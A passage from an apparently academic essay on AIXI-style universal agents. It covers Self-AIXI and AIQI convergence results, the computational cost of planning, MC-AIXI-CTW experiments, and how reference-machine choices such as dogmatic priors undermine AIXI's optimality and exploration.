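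Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

E[V*(h) − V_S(h)] → 0

as the history h grows. Here V* is the highest value that any policy can reach under ξ, which is AIXI's value, and V_S is the value of Self-AIXI. The average is over histories that Self-AIXI itself produces in the true environment. The theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to catch up.

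As with AIXI, the true environment has to be one of those in ξ. Self-AIXI's own policy also has to be one of those in ζ. This second condition is hard to meet because the policy depends on ζ, and a program that predicts its own output can run into contradictions. Catt and colleagues didn't construct a set of policies that meets it, but Wyeth and colleagues later did. They use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in borderline cases. No ordinary program can compute its answers exactly, but one can approach the answers of some such oracles in the limit.

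A further condition concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. The agent's shortfall is the difference between the best possible value and the agent's value. On average, the shortfall after the worst next action must be less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. Catt and colleagues need this condition because ζ learns only from what the agent does, so the agent may reject a good action because it wrongly expects to behave badly afterwards. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues remark that nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments.

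Even then, the theorem compares the two agents by their value under ξ. To show that they also earn the same reward in the true environment, Catt and colleagues assume that ξ correctly predicts what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI.

They also ran a small experiment with the practical approximation of AIXI that combines context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search. Before each action, the program simulated 500 possible futures. The standard version used random actions for the later part of each simulated future, while the self-predicting version used actions that a second context tree predicted from the agent's past behaviour. The table gives the average reward per step at the end of one run of 10,000 steps.

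| Task | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction helped in the last three tasks and made no significant difference in the two easier games. Each task was run only once, so the exact numbers aren't very reliable. Both versions also relied on tree search, so the experiment supports using self-prediction to guide a search but doesn't test whether it can replace one.

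### A self-model that never gets corrected

Self-AIXI doesn't always reach the long-run optimum. Theorem C.24 of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), another paper Hutter co-wrote, covers agents that plan any fixed number of steps and then rely on a self-model. It shows that for some reference machines, such an agent never reaches that optimum.

In the simplest version, the agent has two actions, "up" and "down". Up gives a reward of 0.85 at every step until the agent first goes down, and no reward after that. Down gives a reward of 1, but only if the previous action was also down. With a discount factor of 0.9, always going up has a value of 0.85. Always going down gives no reward on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a value of 0.9. An agent with AIXI's planner would go down if it were given these rules.

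Now suppose Self-AIXI has a correct model of the rules but predicts that it will go up in the future, whatever it does now. Going up then has a value of 0.85. Going down gives no reward now, and none later either, because the agent predicts that it will go straight back up. So it goes up, as ζ predicted, and ζ assigns a higher probability to going up next time. The agent gets a reward of 0.85 per step forever, when it could have had 1 on every step except the first.

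Planning a few more steps ahead doesn't solve the problem. For an agent that plans k steps, Meulemans and colleagues reward "down" only after k earlier downs in a row, and set the reward for "up" between γ^(k+1) and γ^k. The agent would get no reward for any of its k planned downs, and it expects to go back up just when the rewards for down would begin.

But why would the agent still expect to go up after imagining that it had gone down? Going down rules out the policy "always up", so the agent's expectation depends on which other policies have the most weight. Meulemans and colleagues control these weights by designing the reference machine:

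- The machine reserves its shortest codes, of 1, 2, 3 bits and so on, for copies of a single program that contains the true rules of the environment and the policy "always up". Twenty copies have all but about a millionth of the total weight.
- Every other program has a modified version, which acts like the original until it has gone down k times in a row and then always goes up. With twenty copies in the first group, the modified version's code is at least 19 bits shorter than the original's, so it has at least 500,000 times the weight.

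When the agent imagines going down k times, nearly all the remaining weight therefore belongs to policies that are about to go back up.

This is a legitimate universal machine, so switching to it changes program lengths by at most a constant. New data eventually outweigh such a constant when an agent only has to predict, but they don't here, because the agent never goes down and so never finds out what it would do after that. Its predictions of the environment are nearly exact throughout, even for the action it avoids, and its predictions of its own actions come true.

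The example also shows how the condition on untaken actions can fail. While the agent keeps going up, the behaviour that ζ predicts is worth 0.85 out of a possible 0.9, a shortfall of 0.05. After one step down, it is worth almost nothing out of a possible 1, a shortfall about twenty times as large. With a discount factor of 0.9, the condition allows a ratio of only 1.11. The theorem shows that accurate prediction of the environment isn't enough for convergence to AIXI, which needs some further assumption. It doesn't show that Self-AIXI fails on ordinary reference machines, and nobody would choose this one in practice.

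### Predicting the reward directly

An agent can correct a self-model like this by occasionally acting at random. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that Self-AIXI comes close to optimal behaviour without the condition on untaken actions if it takes a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. In the up-and-down example, the agent will sooner or later go down by chance. After that, going up no longer earns a reward, but going down a second time earns a reward of 1 immediately, so the agent goes down. It then updates its self-model to match what it really does after going down.

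Their main result goes further and removes the model of the environment as well. Self-AIXI predicts percepts and its own actions, and derives the value of each action from them. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts the value itself. Its target is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards over the next H steps:

Rₜ = (1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·rₜ₊_H₋₁).

AIQI rounds this number down to one of M levels. It then predicts the level for each possible action, using a mixture ψ over many rules for predicting returns:

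Q(h, a) = Σ_z z · ψ(z | h, a),

where z runs over the M levels. It usually takes the action with the largest Q, and with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. It never simulates a future.

The agent learns each return only H steps later, once all the rewards have arrived. Kim and Lee therefore insert a return into the recorded history only once every N steps, with N larger than H, so that every inserted return is already known. They use N separate predictors, one for each position in the cycle, and at each step the agent uses the predictor for the current position.

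Kim and Lee show how to set H, M, N and τ for any ε above zero so that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible. AIXI has no such guarantee, and in the most general class of environments no deterministic policy can have one for ε below 1/4. The main assumption is again self-referential. The mixture ψ must contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns, which depends on how AIQI acts and therefore on ψ. A reflective oracle is one way to satisfy this assumption.

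AIQI's guarantee requires too much learning for any practical agent to rely on it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires a random action no more than once in a thousand steps on average, returns over 66 steps, 1,000 levels and 104 predictors. The proof has to cover cases in which the best plan is a run of about 38 actions that the agent currently rates as inferior. With two actions to choose from, the agent takes such an action by chance once in 2,000 steps, so a particular run of 38 has a probability of about 1 in 10^125. The predictor's error on the agent's own experience must be smaller than this probability before the proof's guarantee takes effect, although an easy environment may need far less learning.

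The guarantee is also relative to the best value still possible. If a random action destroys something for good, that value falls, and the agent can satisfy the theorem despite the damage. An agent that never stops taking random actions will eventually take any fatal action that remains available.

AIQI has a further weakness when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose the records show a driver who often tried a side road but nearly always turned back, losing ten minutes each time. On the few days the driver continued, the trip was much faster. An agent that predicts returns from these records learns that turning onto the side road usually loses time, so it stays on the main road. An agent that models the environment can learn where each turn leads and work out that it should take the side road and keep going. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases of this kind AIQI stays well short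 of the optimum, although some policy, and therefore AIXI, would reach it. Text also records other people's behaviour, so predicting how their actions turned out isn't the same as knowing how one's own actions could turn out.

### Where the planning goes

Genewein and colleagues judge that the predictor could in principle do most of AIXI's difficult work. Their recipe still includes a planner, and they don't conclude that it is unnecessary. Self-AIXI and AIQI show what that stronger claim would involve, since both make decisions more simply than AIXI does. Over ten steps with two actions, AIXI has to consider 1,024 sequences of actions, each with many possible outcomes. Self-AIXI no longer searches for the best sequence but still has to average over possible futures, which it could approximate by sampling, while AIQI only has to compare two numbers.

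Those numbers are hard to get right because an action's value depends on how well the agent acts afterwards. Catt and colleagues note that if ζ includes all computable policies, it can represent the evaluation and improvement of policies within itself. An ideal self-model could therefore predict a planner's choices by running a planner. A program for exhaustive search is short, and Solomonoff's weights depend on a program's length but not its running time, so such a self-model would get a high weight however long it took to run. The planning would still take place, but inside the predictor, where it would add little to the code length. The Hutter Prize limits running time, so it would rule out such a program for taking too long.

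A predictor with limited time has to learn from experience what the search would have found. Self-prediction thus moves much of the work of planning from when the agent decides to when it learns. The more often the agent meets similar problems, the more work this saves, because the agent can reuse what it has learned. A commuter who has driven both roads for a year doesn't need to plan the trip each morning, but would still have to look at a map in an unfamiliar city.

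Self-AIXI must predict its own actions and AIQI must predict its own returns, but enwik9 contains neither. Catt and colleagues expect strong sequence predictors, such as language models, to suit Self-AIXI, but those models would still have to learn from the agent's own actions and rewards. An agent could use a winning entry's learning method if that method also works on such data.

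## The view that planning is the harder part

A better compressor couldn't help an agent that already has a perfect model of its environment, but the agent would still have to choose its actions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), by Hutter and Samuel Rathmanner, treats that choice as a solved problem, because decision theory specifies the best action in any known environment. But finding that action can take so much computation that most of the work remains even with a perfect model.

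### A perfect model of chess

The rules of chess fit in a few pages of code, and a program that contains them can predict with certainty the position that follows any legal move. The rules don't determine which reply an opponent will choose, but Hutter explains in a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Marcus Hutter*, that the optimal strategy is to assume the opponent will always make the best one. The program's remaining work is to follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backward from the results.

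If each position offers about 30 legal moves and the two players make 80 moves in total, there are about 10^118 possible sequences of moves. Many of these sequences pass through the same positions, but there are still more than 10^40 different positions. Hutter calls such planning "computable, but intractable", and perfect play still can't be computed in practice.

Code length hardly reflects the computation that planning requires. With perfect play on both sides, chess is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, so the result takes less than 1.6 bits to write down. Even a list of the best move in every position has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program containing the rules and an exhaustive search would eventually print it. A compressor with a time limit couldn't use that program. It would have to store much of the list or find shortcuts like those strong players use.

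AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had the rules of chess from the start, so it spent all its training learning which positions are good and which moves to consider. Hutter recalls that it rediscovered the famous openings within four hours of playing against itself. One can call this prediction too, since its network learned to predict the results of searches and games, but AlphaZero first had to search and play to produce those results.

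### How the search grows

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) show in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that the time needed to calculate expectimax directly grows like (A × X)^m, where A is the number of possible actions, X is the number of possible percepts and m is the number of steps the agent plans ahead. With 10 actions, 10 percepts and 10 steps, there are 10^20 branches. A computer that checked a billion branches per second would need about 3,200 years. Adding an eleventh step would multiply that time by 100, so a computer 100 times faster could plan only one step further ahead in the same time.

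Better prediction sometimes reduces the computation needed. If the model could predict with certainty which percept would follow each action, only the 10^10 action sequences would remain, and the same computer could check them in ten seconds. In a noisy environment, though, even a perfect model can't predict every percept with certainty. In a predictable environment, the number of action sequences still grows tenfold with every step.

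A shorter horizon also reduces the computation needed for the search, but Hutter points out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that every fixed horizon is too short for some problem. An agent that looks only five steps ahead plays terrible chess, and Go probably requires looking further. Hutter has proposed a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, so that a five-year-old agent plans five years ahead and a hundred-year-old agent plans a hundred years ahead. If the agent calculated expectimax directly, the computation needed for each decision would grow exponentially with its age.

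### Problems with a known structure

Expectimax treats every history as different, even when many histories lead to the same situation. In a Markov decision problem, the agent can see the current state, and the state contains everything that matters for the future. The agent can therefore work out the value of each state once and reuse it. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 10 possible outcomes of each action and 10 steps, this takes about a million calculations instead of 10^20.

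Many problems are harder because the agent sees only clues about the state, as a doctor sees symptoms. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites the following results on how hard planning is when the agent already knows the rules.

| What the agent sees | Horizon | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | Finite or infinite | P-complete | An algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, but it is as hard as any problem of that kind |
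| Only clues | Finite | PSPACE-complete | It is as hard as any problem that a polynomial amount of memory suffices to solve |
| Only clues | Infinite | Undecidable | No program gives the right answer in every case |

"Polynomial" means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For the first row, the size includes a list of every state, so the result is useful for a problem with a thousand states but not for chess, where a few pages of rules generate more than 10^40 states.

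Deciding whether any policy has an expected reward above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete. This holds even if the agent's actions only provide information about the hidden state and can't change it. A doctor choosing which tests to order, and in what sequence, faces the same difficulty, because the best next test depends on every result that might come back.

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for PSPACE-complete problems or proved that none exists. All three results in the table concern the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation than worst-case bounds suggest. Chess programs, for instance, beat the best human players without playing perfectly. An agent may likewise plan well in the environments it meets. The strongest claim these results support is that no general planning method can be both exact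 and efficient, unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

### What no program can compute

If one ignores running time and asks only what a program can compute at all, prediction turns out to be the harder part. Leike and Hutter compare the two using a hierarchy of levels:

- A quantity is computable if some program can calculate it to any desired precision and then stop.
- It is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer so that the answers approach the right one. We can stop the program at any time and use its latest answer, but in general we can't tell how close that answer is.
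- At higher levels, no ordinary program can even approach the answer in this way. It would need an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as whether a given program will ever stop.

If the agent knows the true environment and the environment is computable, near-optimal action is computable. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent only needs to come within 0.1 of the best possible value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent can then ignore rewards more than 29 steps away. With 10 actions and 10 percepts, it has to search 10^58 branches, which is finite but far too many to search in practice. This is compatible with the undecidability result, which concerns whether the value exceeds an exact threshold. An approximate value can't settle that if the true value is at the threshold or very close to it.

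*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that Solomonoff's predictions are only limit computable. To approximate M(x), a computer can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ finishes printing x. This total can only rise. But the probability that the next bit is a 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), which can rise or fall as the two totals grow. A short program may run for years before printing its next bit, and that bit can change the prediction considerably.

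No cleverer method can avoid this. Suppose a program could compute Solomonoff's predictions. Another program could then use it to generate an endless sequence of bits, always choosing a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. Encoding this sequence with the predictor would take at least one bit per symbol, so the total would grow without limit. But a program of fixed length generates the whole sequence, so by Hutter's proof for sequences without randomness, the predictor must encode it in a finite total number of bits. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute Solomonoff's predictions.

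AIXI has to both predict and plan, but near-optimal AIXI is also only limit computable, so by this measure planning makes its task no harder than prediction alone.

| Task | Near-optimal | Exactly optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in a known, computable environment | Computable | Limit computable |
| Acting as AIXI | Limit computable | At most one level higher |

The right-hand column is higher because of ties. Suppose the agent calculates the values of going left and going right to more and more decimal places. If the values differ, the agent will eventually find out which is larger. If they are equal, the digits will keep matching, but the agent can never rule out a difference further along, so it never learns that either action would do. An agent that accepts a small loss can stop once its estimates are accurate enough and take whichever action looks better.

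For an infinite horizon, the result for near-optimal AIXI also depends on how one defines value. Some programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop producing percepts, as if the world had ended. Hutter's original definition counted rewards only in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. An agent using the original definition chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives, which corrects this choice and makes near-optimal AIXI limit computable. With the original definition, it isn't limit computable on some reference machines.

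This comparison supports Hutter's claim that the incomputable part of AIXI is Solomonoff induction. It doesn't show that planning is easy, because the hierarchy puts a search of ten branches on the same level as a search of 10^58. AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of the agent, shows that a computable agent can still be impractical. It considers every program shorter than l bits that takes less than time t per step, and follows the one with the highest value it can prove. For l = 1,000 there are about 10^301 such programs. Hutter accepts that no one will ever have the resources to run AIXItl. He considers theories that ignore computation extremely useful, but grants that a notion of intelligence that included computational limits would be even more useful, if anyone could find a satisfactory one.

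### A small agent with both parts

Anyone who builds an agent must make both prediction and planning computationally feasible. Veness and colleagues did this in 2010 with a program called MC-AIXI-CTW, the first practical approximation of AIXI. Its model is a data compressor, context tree weighting, which predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits that came before. One tree might use the last two bits in some situations and the last ten in others, and count how often a 1 followed in each. The method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, which they set between 32 and 96 bits, and gives more weight to smaller trees. It computes this average exactly, and the time per step doesn't grow with the length of the history.

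For planning, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it picks an action, draws a percept at random from the model's predictions, and repeats these steps until it reaches the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update its running average for each action along the way. In later simulations, it favors actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Beyond the part of the tree it has built so far, it picks actions at random. With enough simulations, the averages approach the expectimax values for the model. The model updates on the simulated percepts during each simulation, so the search accounts for what the agent would learn along the way. The model returns to its original state afterward.

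Veness and colleagues tested the program on eight small tasks. Three were mazes or grids in which the agent gets little or no information about its position. The others were tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, a three-card version of poker, rock-paper-scissors against a partly predictable opponent, and two versions of a problem called Tiger. The program wasn't given the rules of any task, but it came close to optimal play on all eight. The table shows how many steps of experience and how many simulations per decision this took, along with the average reward per step. For comparison, it also shows the average reward of a simpler planner with the same model and number of simulations, which tries each possible first action and then continues at random.

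| Task | Experience (steps) | Simulations per decision | Reward with tree search | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
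| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Whether learning or planning needed more work depended on the task. Poker took five million steps to learn, but after that 250 simulations, or a tenth of a second, were enough for each decision. The Tiger problems took far less experience but more than ten seconds of search per decision. On most tasks, 1,000 simulations gave good results.

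In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. The agent receives a reward of −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for opening the other, and −1 for listening, which indicates the correct door 85 percent of the time. After listening once, the agent can expect to lose 6.5 by opening the more promising door, so it should listen again. If the second sound agrees with the first, the agent is 97 percent sure of the correct door and can expect to gain 6.7 by opening it. Comparing the immediate rewards is enough to get these decisions right, so the simpler planner does almost as well as the tree search.

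Extended Tiger adds a chair. The agent has to stand up before it can open a door, but it can only hear the tiger while seated, and the gold is now worth 30. The simpler planner assumes that it will act at random after standing up. Opening a random door gives −35 on average, so the planner rates standing up as a mistake however well the agent knows where the tiger is. Its score of −0.97 is about what it would get by listening forever. The tree search, using the same model, finds that it can stand up and then choose the correct door.

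Planning also helps in rock-paper-scissors, though less obviously. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it plays rock again. Against a random move, scissors does as well on average as any other choice, but it loses to rock a third of the time, and the agent can then win the next round with paper. Playing scissors until it loses to rock, then paper for the next round, earns an average of 0.25 per round, which the tree search achieved.

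On the other six tasks the planner made almost no difference. Veness and colleagues attribute this to the modest tasks they chose, in which learning an accurate model matters more than planning several steps ahead. They also say that the best policy for such problems is not difficult to find given the full model. These results support the view that acting well depends mostly on prediction, but only for problems where planning is easy.

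A ninth task, a version of Pacman, was much larger, with about 10^60 possible states. The agent could see only nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and it could smell food a few squares away. Its score improved with more experience and with more simulations. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are vulnerable. It sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts nearby, possibly because it looked only four steps ahead during training.

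With a short horizon, the program also loses much of AIXI's ability to explore, because a search that stops after a few steps misses most of the later value of new information. In the earlier example, even AIXI didn't try right with three steps to go. Veness and colleagues' program looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead, so they made it take random actions during training. They call the full solution computationally intractable unless the horizon is unrealistically small. An agent that can't plan far ahead is therefore also limited in what it learns, because it won't seek out the experience that would improve its model.

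Veness and colleagues also tried replacing the random actions late in each simulation with predictions of the search's choices, which improved results in the cheese maze. The Self-AIXI experiment later made the same replacement.

### Better models with the same planner

On the podcast, Hutter says that the predicting part of such an agent will improve as compressors do. Later approximations have mostly changed the model and kept the tree search. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the most recent bits with answers to yes-or-no questions about the history, such as whether the infection rate is above a certain level. Its program, Φ-AIXI-CTW, starts with a large set of questions and keeps those that help predict rewards.

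They tested it on a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate some people or quarantine some, each with a penalty. When the vaccine was weak, the agent learned to quarantine almost all the time, and it ended the epidemic quickly. When the vaccine was stronger, it mostly vaccinated and used quarantine at well-chosen moments. Its behaviour wasn't optimal, except perhaps with the weak vaccine. For example, it never learned that vaccinating someone more than twice has no further benefit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the questions, none of which recorded enough about past vaccinations, so a better search wouldn't have helped.

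The new model also reduced the computation needed for planning. The answers to the selected questions define a fairly small number of states, so the program could keep its search tree from one decision to the next and needed far fewer simulations. But the change to the model simplified the search by leaving things out, whereas a lossless compressor has to preserve every detail of its data.

The next version, DynamicHedgeAIXI, accepts new models while it is running. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023) imagine a human expert supplying them. In the experiments, they simulated the expert by adding a model every 4,000 steps, with a growing share of useful questions. On the epidemic task and one where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger, the agent made no progress until useful models arrived, then improved quickly. The planner stayed the same throughout,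 so the model must have held the agent back.

The taxi task normally uses a five-by-five grid. Yang-Zhao and colleagues reduced it to two by five, partly to shorten the planning horizon. Their guarantee for the agent also weakens as the horizon grows, because its limit on the total squared error in the agent's value estimates grows with the cube of the horizon. Looking twice as far ahead makes that limit eight times as large. These experiments can show that a better model helps when a short search is enough, but not how much it would help on problems that need a long one.

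In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still describe algorithms that approximate AIXI as impractical. They also list robust planning among current AI models' weaknesses, even though these models predict text far better than context tree weighting does.

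## The view that an agent can predict perfectly and still act badly

AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition, so the computation needed for planning is no obstacle. It can still act badly for as long as it runs, even while correctly predicting everything it sees, because an agent collects evidence only about the actions it takes. Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because its predictions don't affect the sequence it predicts. Its guarantee depends on this, so it doesn't carry over to the agent that Hutter built on it.

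### A third program for left and right

In the earlier choice between left and right, AIXI tried right whenever it had more than four steps remaining. Left gave a reward of 0.5 per step under both programs. Right gave nothing under program A and 1 per step under program B. We can add a program C, under which left also gives 0.5 per step, but once the agent has gone right it never gets any reward again, whatever it does.

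Let the weights be 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for C. A and B keep their ratio of four to one, and C could stand for a 10-bit program and a 12-bit program that behave identically. With m steps to go, staying left earns 0.5m under all three. Trying right earns m if B is true. If A is true, it earns nothing on the first step and 0.5 on each of the others, and if C is true it earns nothing at all. The expected total is

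0.1 · m + 0.4 · 0.5(m − 1) + 0.5 · 0 = 0.3m − 0.2,

which is less than 0.5m for every m. The agent never tries right, however far ahead it plans.

If B is true, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step forever when it could receive 1. At each step it predicts that left will give 0.5, and it is correct every time. All three programs imply the same prediction, so their weights never change. After a million steps the agent still gives C a probability of 0.5.

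In general, with weights a, b and c, the agent tries right only when m(b − c) > a. Without C, the condition is 0.2m > 0.8, which gives the earlier threshold of m > 4. If C is at least as probable as B, the agent never tries right, however long the horizon, because a longer horizon raises the possible loss as fast as the possible gain.

### What one bit can cost

Adding C amounts to switching to a slightly different reference machine. The switch halves the weights of A and B, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1. If B is true and someone else chooses the actions and goes right, encoding the resulting percepts takes log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, on the old machine and log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, on the new one. The predictor loses that one bit once, however long the sequence is, while AIXI loses 0.5 reward on every step when it chooses the actions itself.

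The length of the translator between the two machines always limits a predictor's loss in this way. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI can have no such guarantee.

AIXI does keep a guarantee for on-policy prediction, which means predicting what follows the actions the agent does take. Hutter proved a version of it in 2005. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, strengthens it. If the agent follows a policy π in a computable environment μ, then with probability 1

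V_ξ(π) − V_μ(π) → 0

as the history grows. V_μ(π) is the value that π really has from the current point on, and V_ξ(π) is the value that the mixture assigns to it. Leike derives the same result for a predictor whose probabilities come from the length of the shortest program that outputs the percepts, so an ideal compressor would also learn what the agent's own policy is worth.

Neither predictor has to learn what a different policy would be worth. In the example, the agent correctly values always going left at 0.5 per step, but it values trying right at about 0.3 per step when the true value is 1.

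### Dogma and indifference

Leike and Hutter turn the idea behind program C into a way of making AIXI follow almost any rule. Take any computable policy π, such as always doing nothing. They construct a reference machine on which AIXI follows π for as long as it expects π to be worth more than some small number ε, where values run from 0 to 1. They call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior. The new mixture is

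ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ν is an environment that behaves exactly like ξ until the agent takes an action that π would not take, and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so no observation changes the agent's probabilities of 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. Departing from π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth less than ε. Following π is worth more than ε by assumption, so AIXI follows π.

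With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that any departure will end all its rewards, and it accepts any policy that it values above 0.01. Yet ξ still has weight 0.005 in the new mixture, so switching to that mixture would add at most 7.6 bits to a predictor's code length.

Even an agent whose only task is prediction can fail in this way. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π is a policy that gets only every third bit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI gets two out of three bits wrong, which is worse than random guessing. Its on-policy predictions still converge, so it learns to predict which of its answers will earn no reward. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at this task with a horizon of one step, because a threat to later rewards can't affect its choice.

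Their other construction, the indifference prior, works for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. If there are two actions, the new machine uses the first m bits of each program, one for each step, and swaps the agent's action for the other one whenever the bit is 1. It then runs the rest of the program on the resulting actions. Every sequence of m bits has the same weight, so each action is as likely to be swapped as not, and learning whether one action was swapped doesn't help the agent at the next step. The percepts therefore have the same probabilities whatever the agent does, so all policies are equally good.

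This result is less troubling for Hutter's argument than the dogmatic prior, because here prediction gets worse too. No program on the new machine is shorter than m bits, so Solomonoff's bound allows a mistake at each of the m steps. The machine also has to be designed for a particular lifetime, and the result fails if the agent lives longer.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

The Legg-Hutter score weights environments by their simplicity on some reference machine, and AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if the score uses the same machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that on some other machine AIXI scores at most ε while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε. They choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to one environment, in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever.

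Conversely, every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the top score on some machine. The proof uses the dogmatic prior to construct a machine that makes AIXI imitate the policy. AIXI has the top score on that machine, so the policy it imitates scores about as high as possible.

Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the machine, but every policy has it when the comparison covers all computable environments. Always going right failed this requirement earlier because the comparison covered only two environments. If a rival does better than a policy π somewhere, the two must choose differently after some history. Some environment reproduces that history and then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that chooses as π does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't stop π from being Pareto optimal.

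Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the reference machine, though they allow that it may serve as a gold standard. In the 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter still described AIXI as provably the most intelligent agent anyone could build. That is true if we use the same reference machine to define both the agent and intelligence.

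### An agent that decides it has seen enough

A careful choice of reference machine could rule out dogmatic priors, but AIXI would still not be asymptotically optimal, even in the weak sense. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, its value approaches the best value still possible. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero on average over time. Hutter conjectured in his 2005 book that AIXI meets the weak standard. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The proof works for every reference machine.

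In Leike's short version of the argument, staying put in an environment μ gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The agent can also go on a trip, which gives no reward and lasts for nearly its whole horizon. Suppose AIXI made infinitely many such trips. Its predictions for its own policy would become accurate, so at the start of a late trip it would expect almost no reward. But nothing it had seen would count against μ, so it would still give μ at least the initial weight w. Its expected reward per step for staying put would therefore be at least 0.5w. An agent that maximises expected reward would then choose to stay put, so AIXI must eventually stop making trips.

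A second environment is identical to μ up to that point, but then changes so that leaving would give a reward of 1 per step. AIXI observes no difference, so it stays and gets half the reward it could, forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

However, the standard is very demanding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable policy is even weakly optimal in all computable deterministic environments. For any such policy, one of these environments runs the agent's program and rewards every action except the one the agent is about to take. They also find a weakly optimal policy for agents with a constant discount factor, but no computer could run it.

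### Whether planning explores enough

Hutter says on the podcast that AIXI needs nothing extra in order to explore, because Bayesian learning and long-term planning together already imply exploration, and in simple settings they imply the right amount of it. The example is a choice between two medical treatments of unknown effectiveness. Someone has to try both to learn which is better, without harming too many patients.

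The theory supports this for some classes of problems, such as Markov decision problems in which the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent whose mixture covers only these problems eventually acts optimally if its horizon keeps growing. Learning such an environment from scratch takes a limited number of steps, so the reward lost while learning becomes a vanishing share of the reward the agent can still get.

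A growing horizon can make asymptotic optimality harder to achieve when the environment may be any computable one. The agent has to keep exploring, each time for a whole horizon, because the environment may have changed since it last explored. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, as Hutter proposed, each round of exploration takes up a fixed share of its life so far, and the agent's average loss can't shrink to zero. Lattimore and Hutter prove that with such a horizon no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal.

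Hutter also cites a theorem that AIXI is "self-optimizing". Leike writes that this theorem has caused great confusion because its original statement was not explicit about how the history is generated. Under the theorem, a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if the history comes from a policy that explores enough. The theorem doesn't establish that AIXI's own policy explores enough, and Orseau's result shows that in general it doesn't.

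One can still defend AIXI's refusal to go right in the three-program example. Given the weights, staying left has the highest expected reward, and if C is true it saves the agent from ruin. Genewein and colleagues claim only this when they call AIXI optimal on average under the universal prior. The defence is only as good as the prior, and the prior's influence never fades if the agent never tests whether the dangers it avoids are real.

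### Looking for a natural machine

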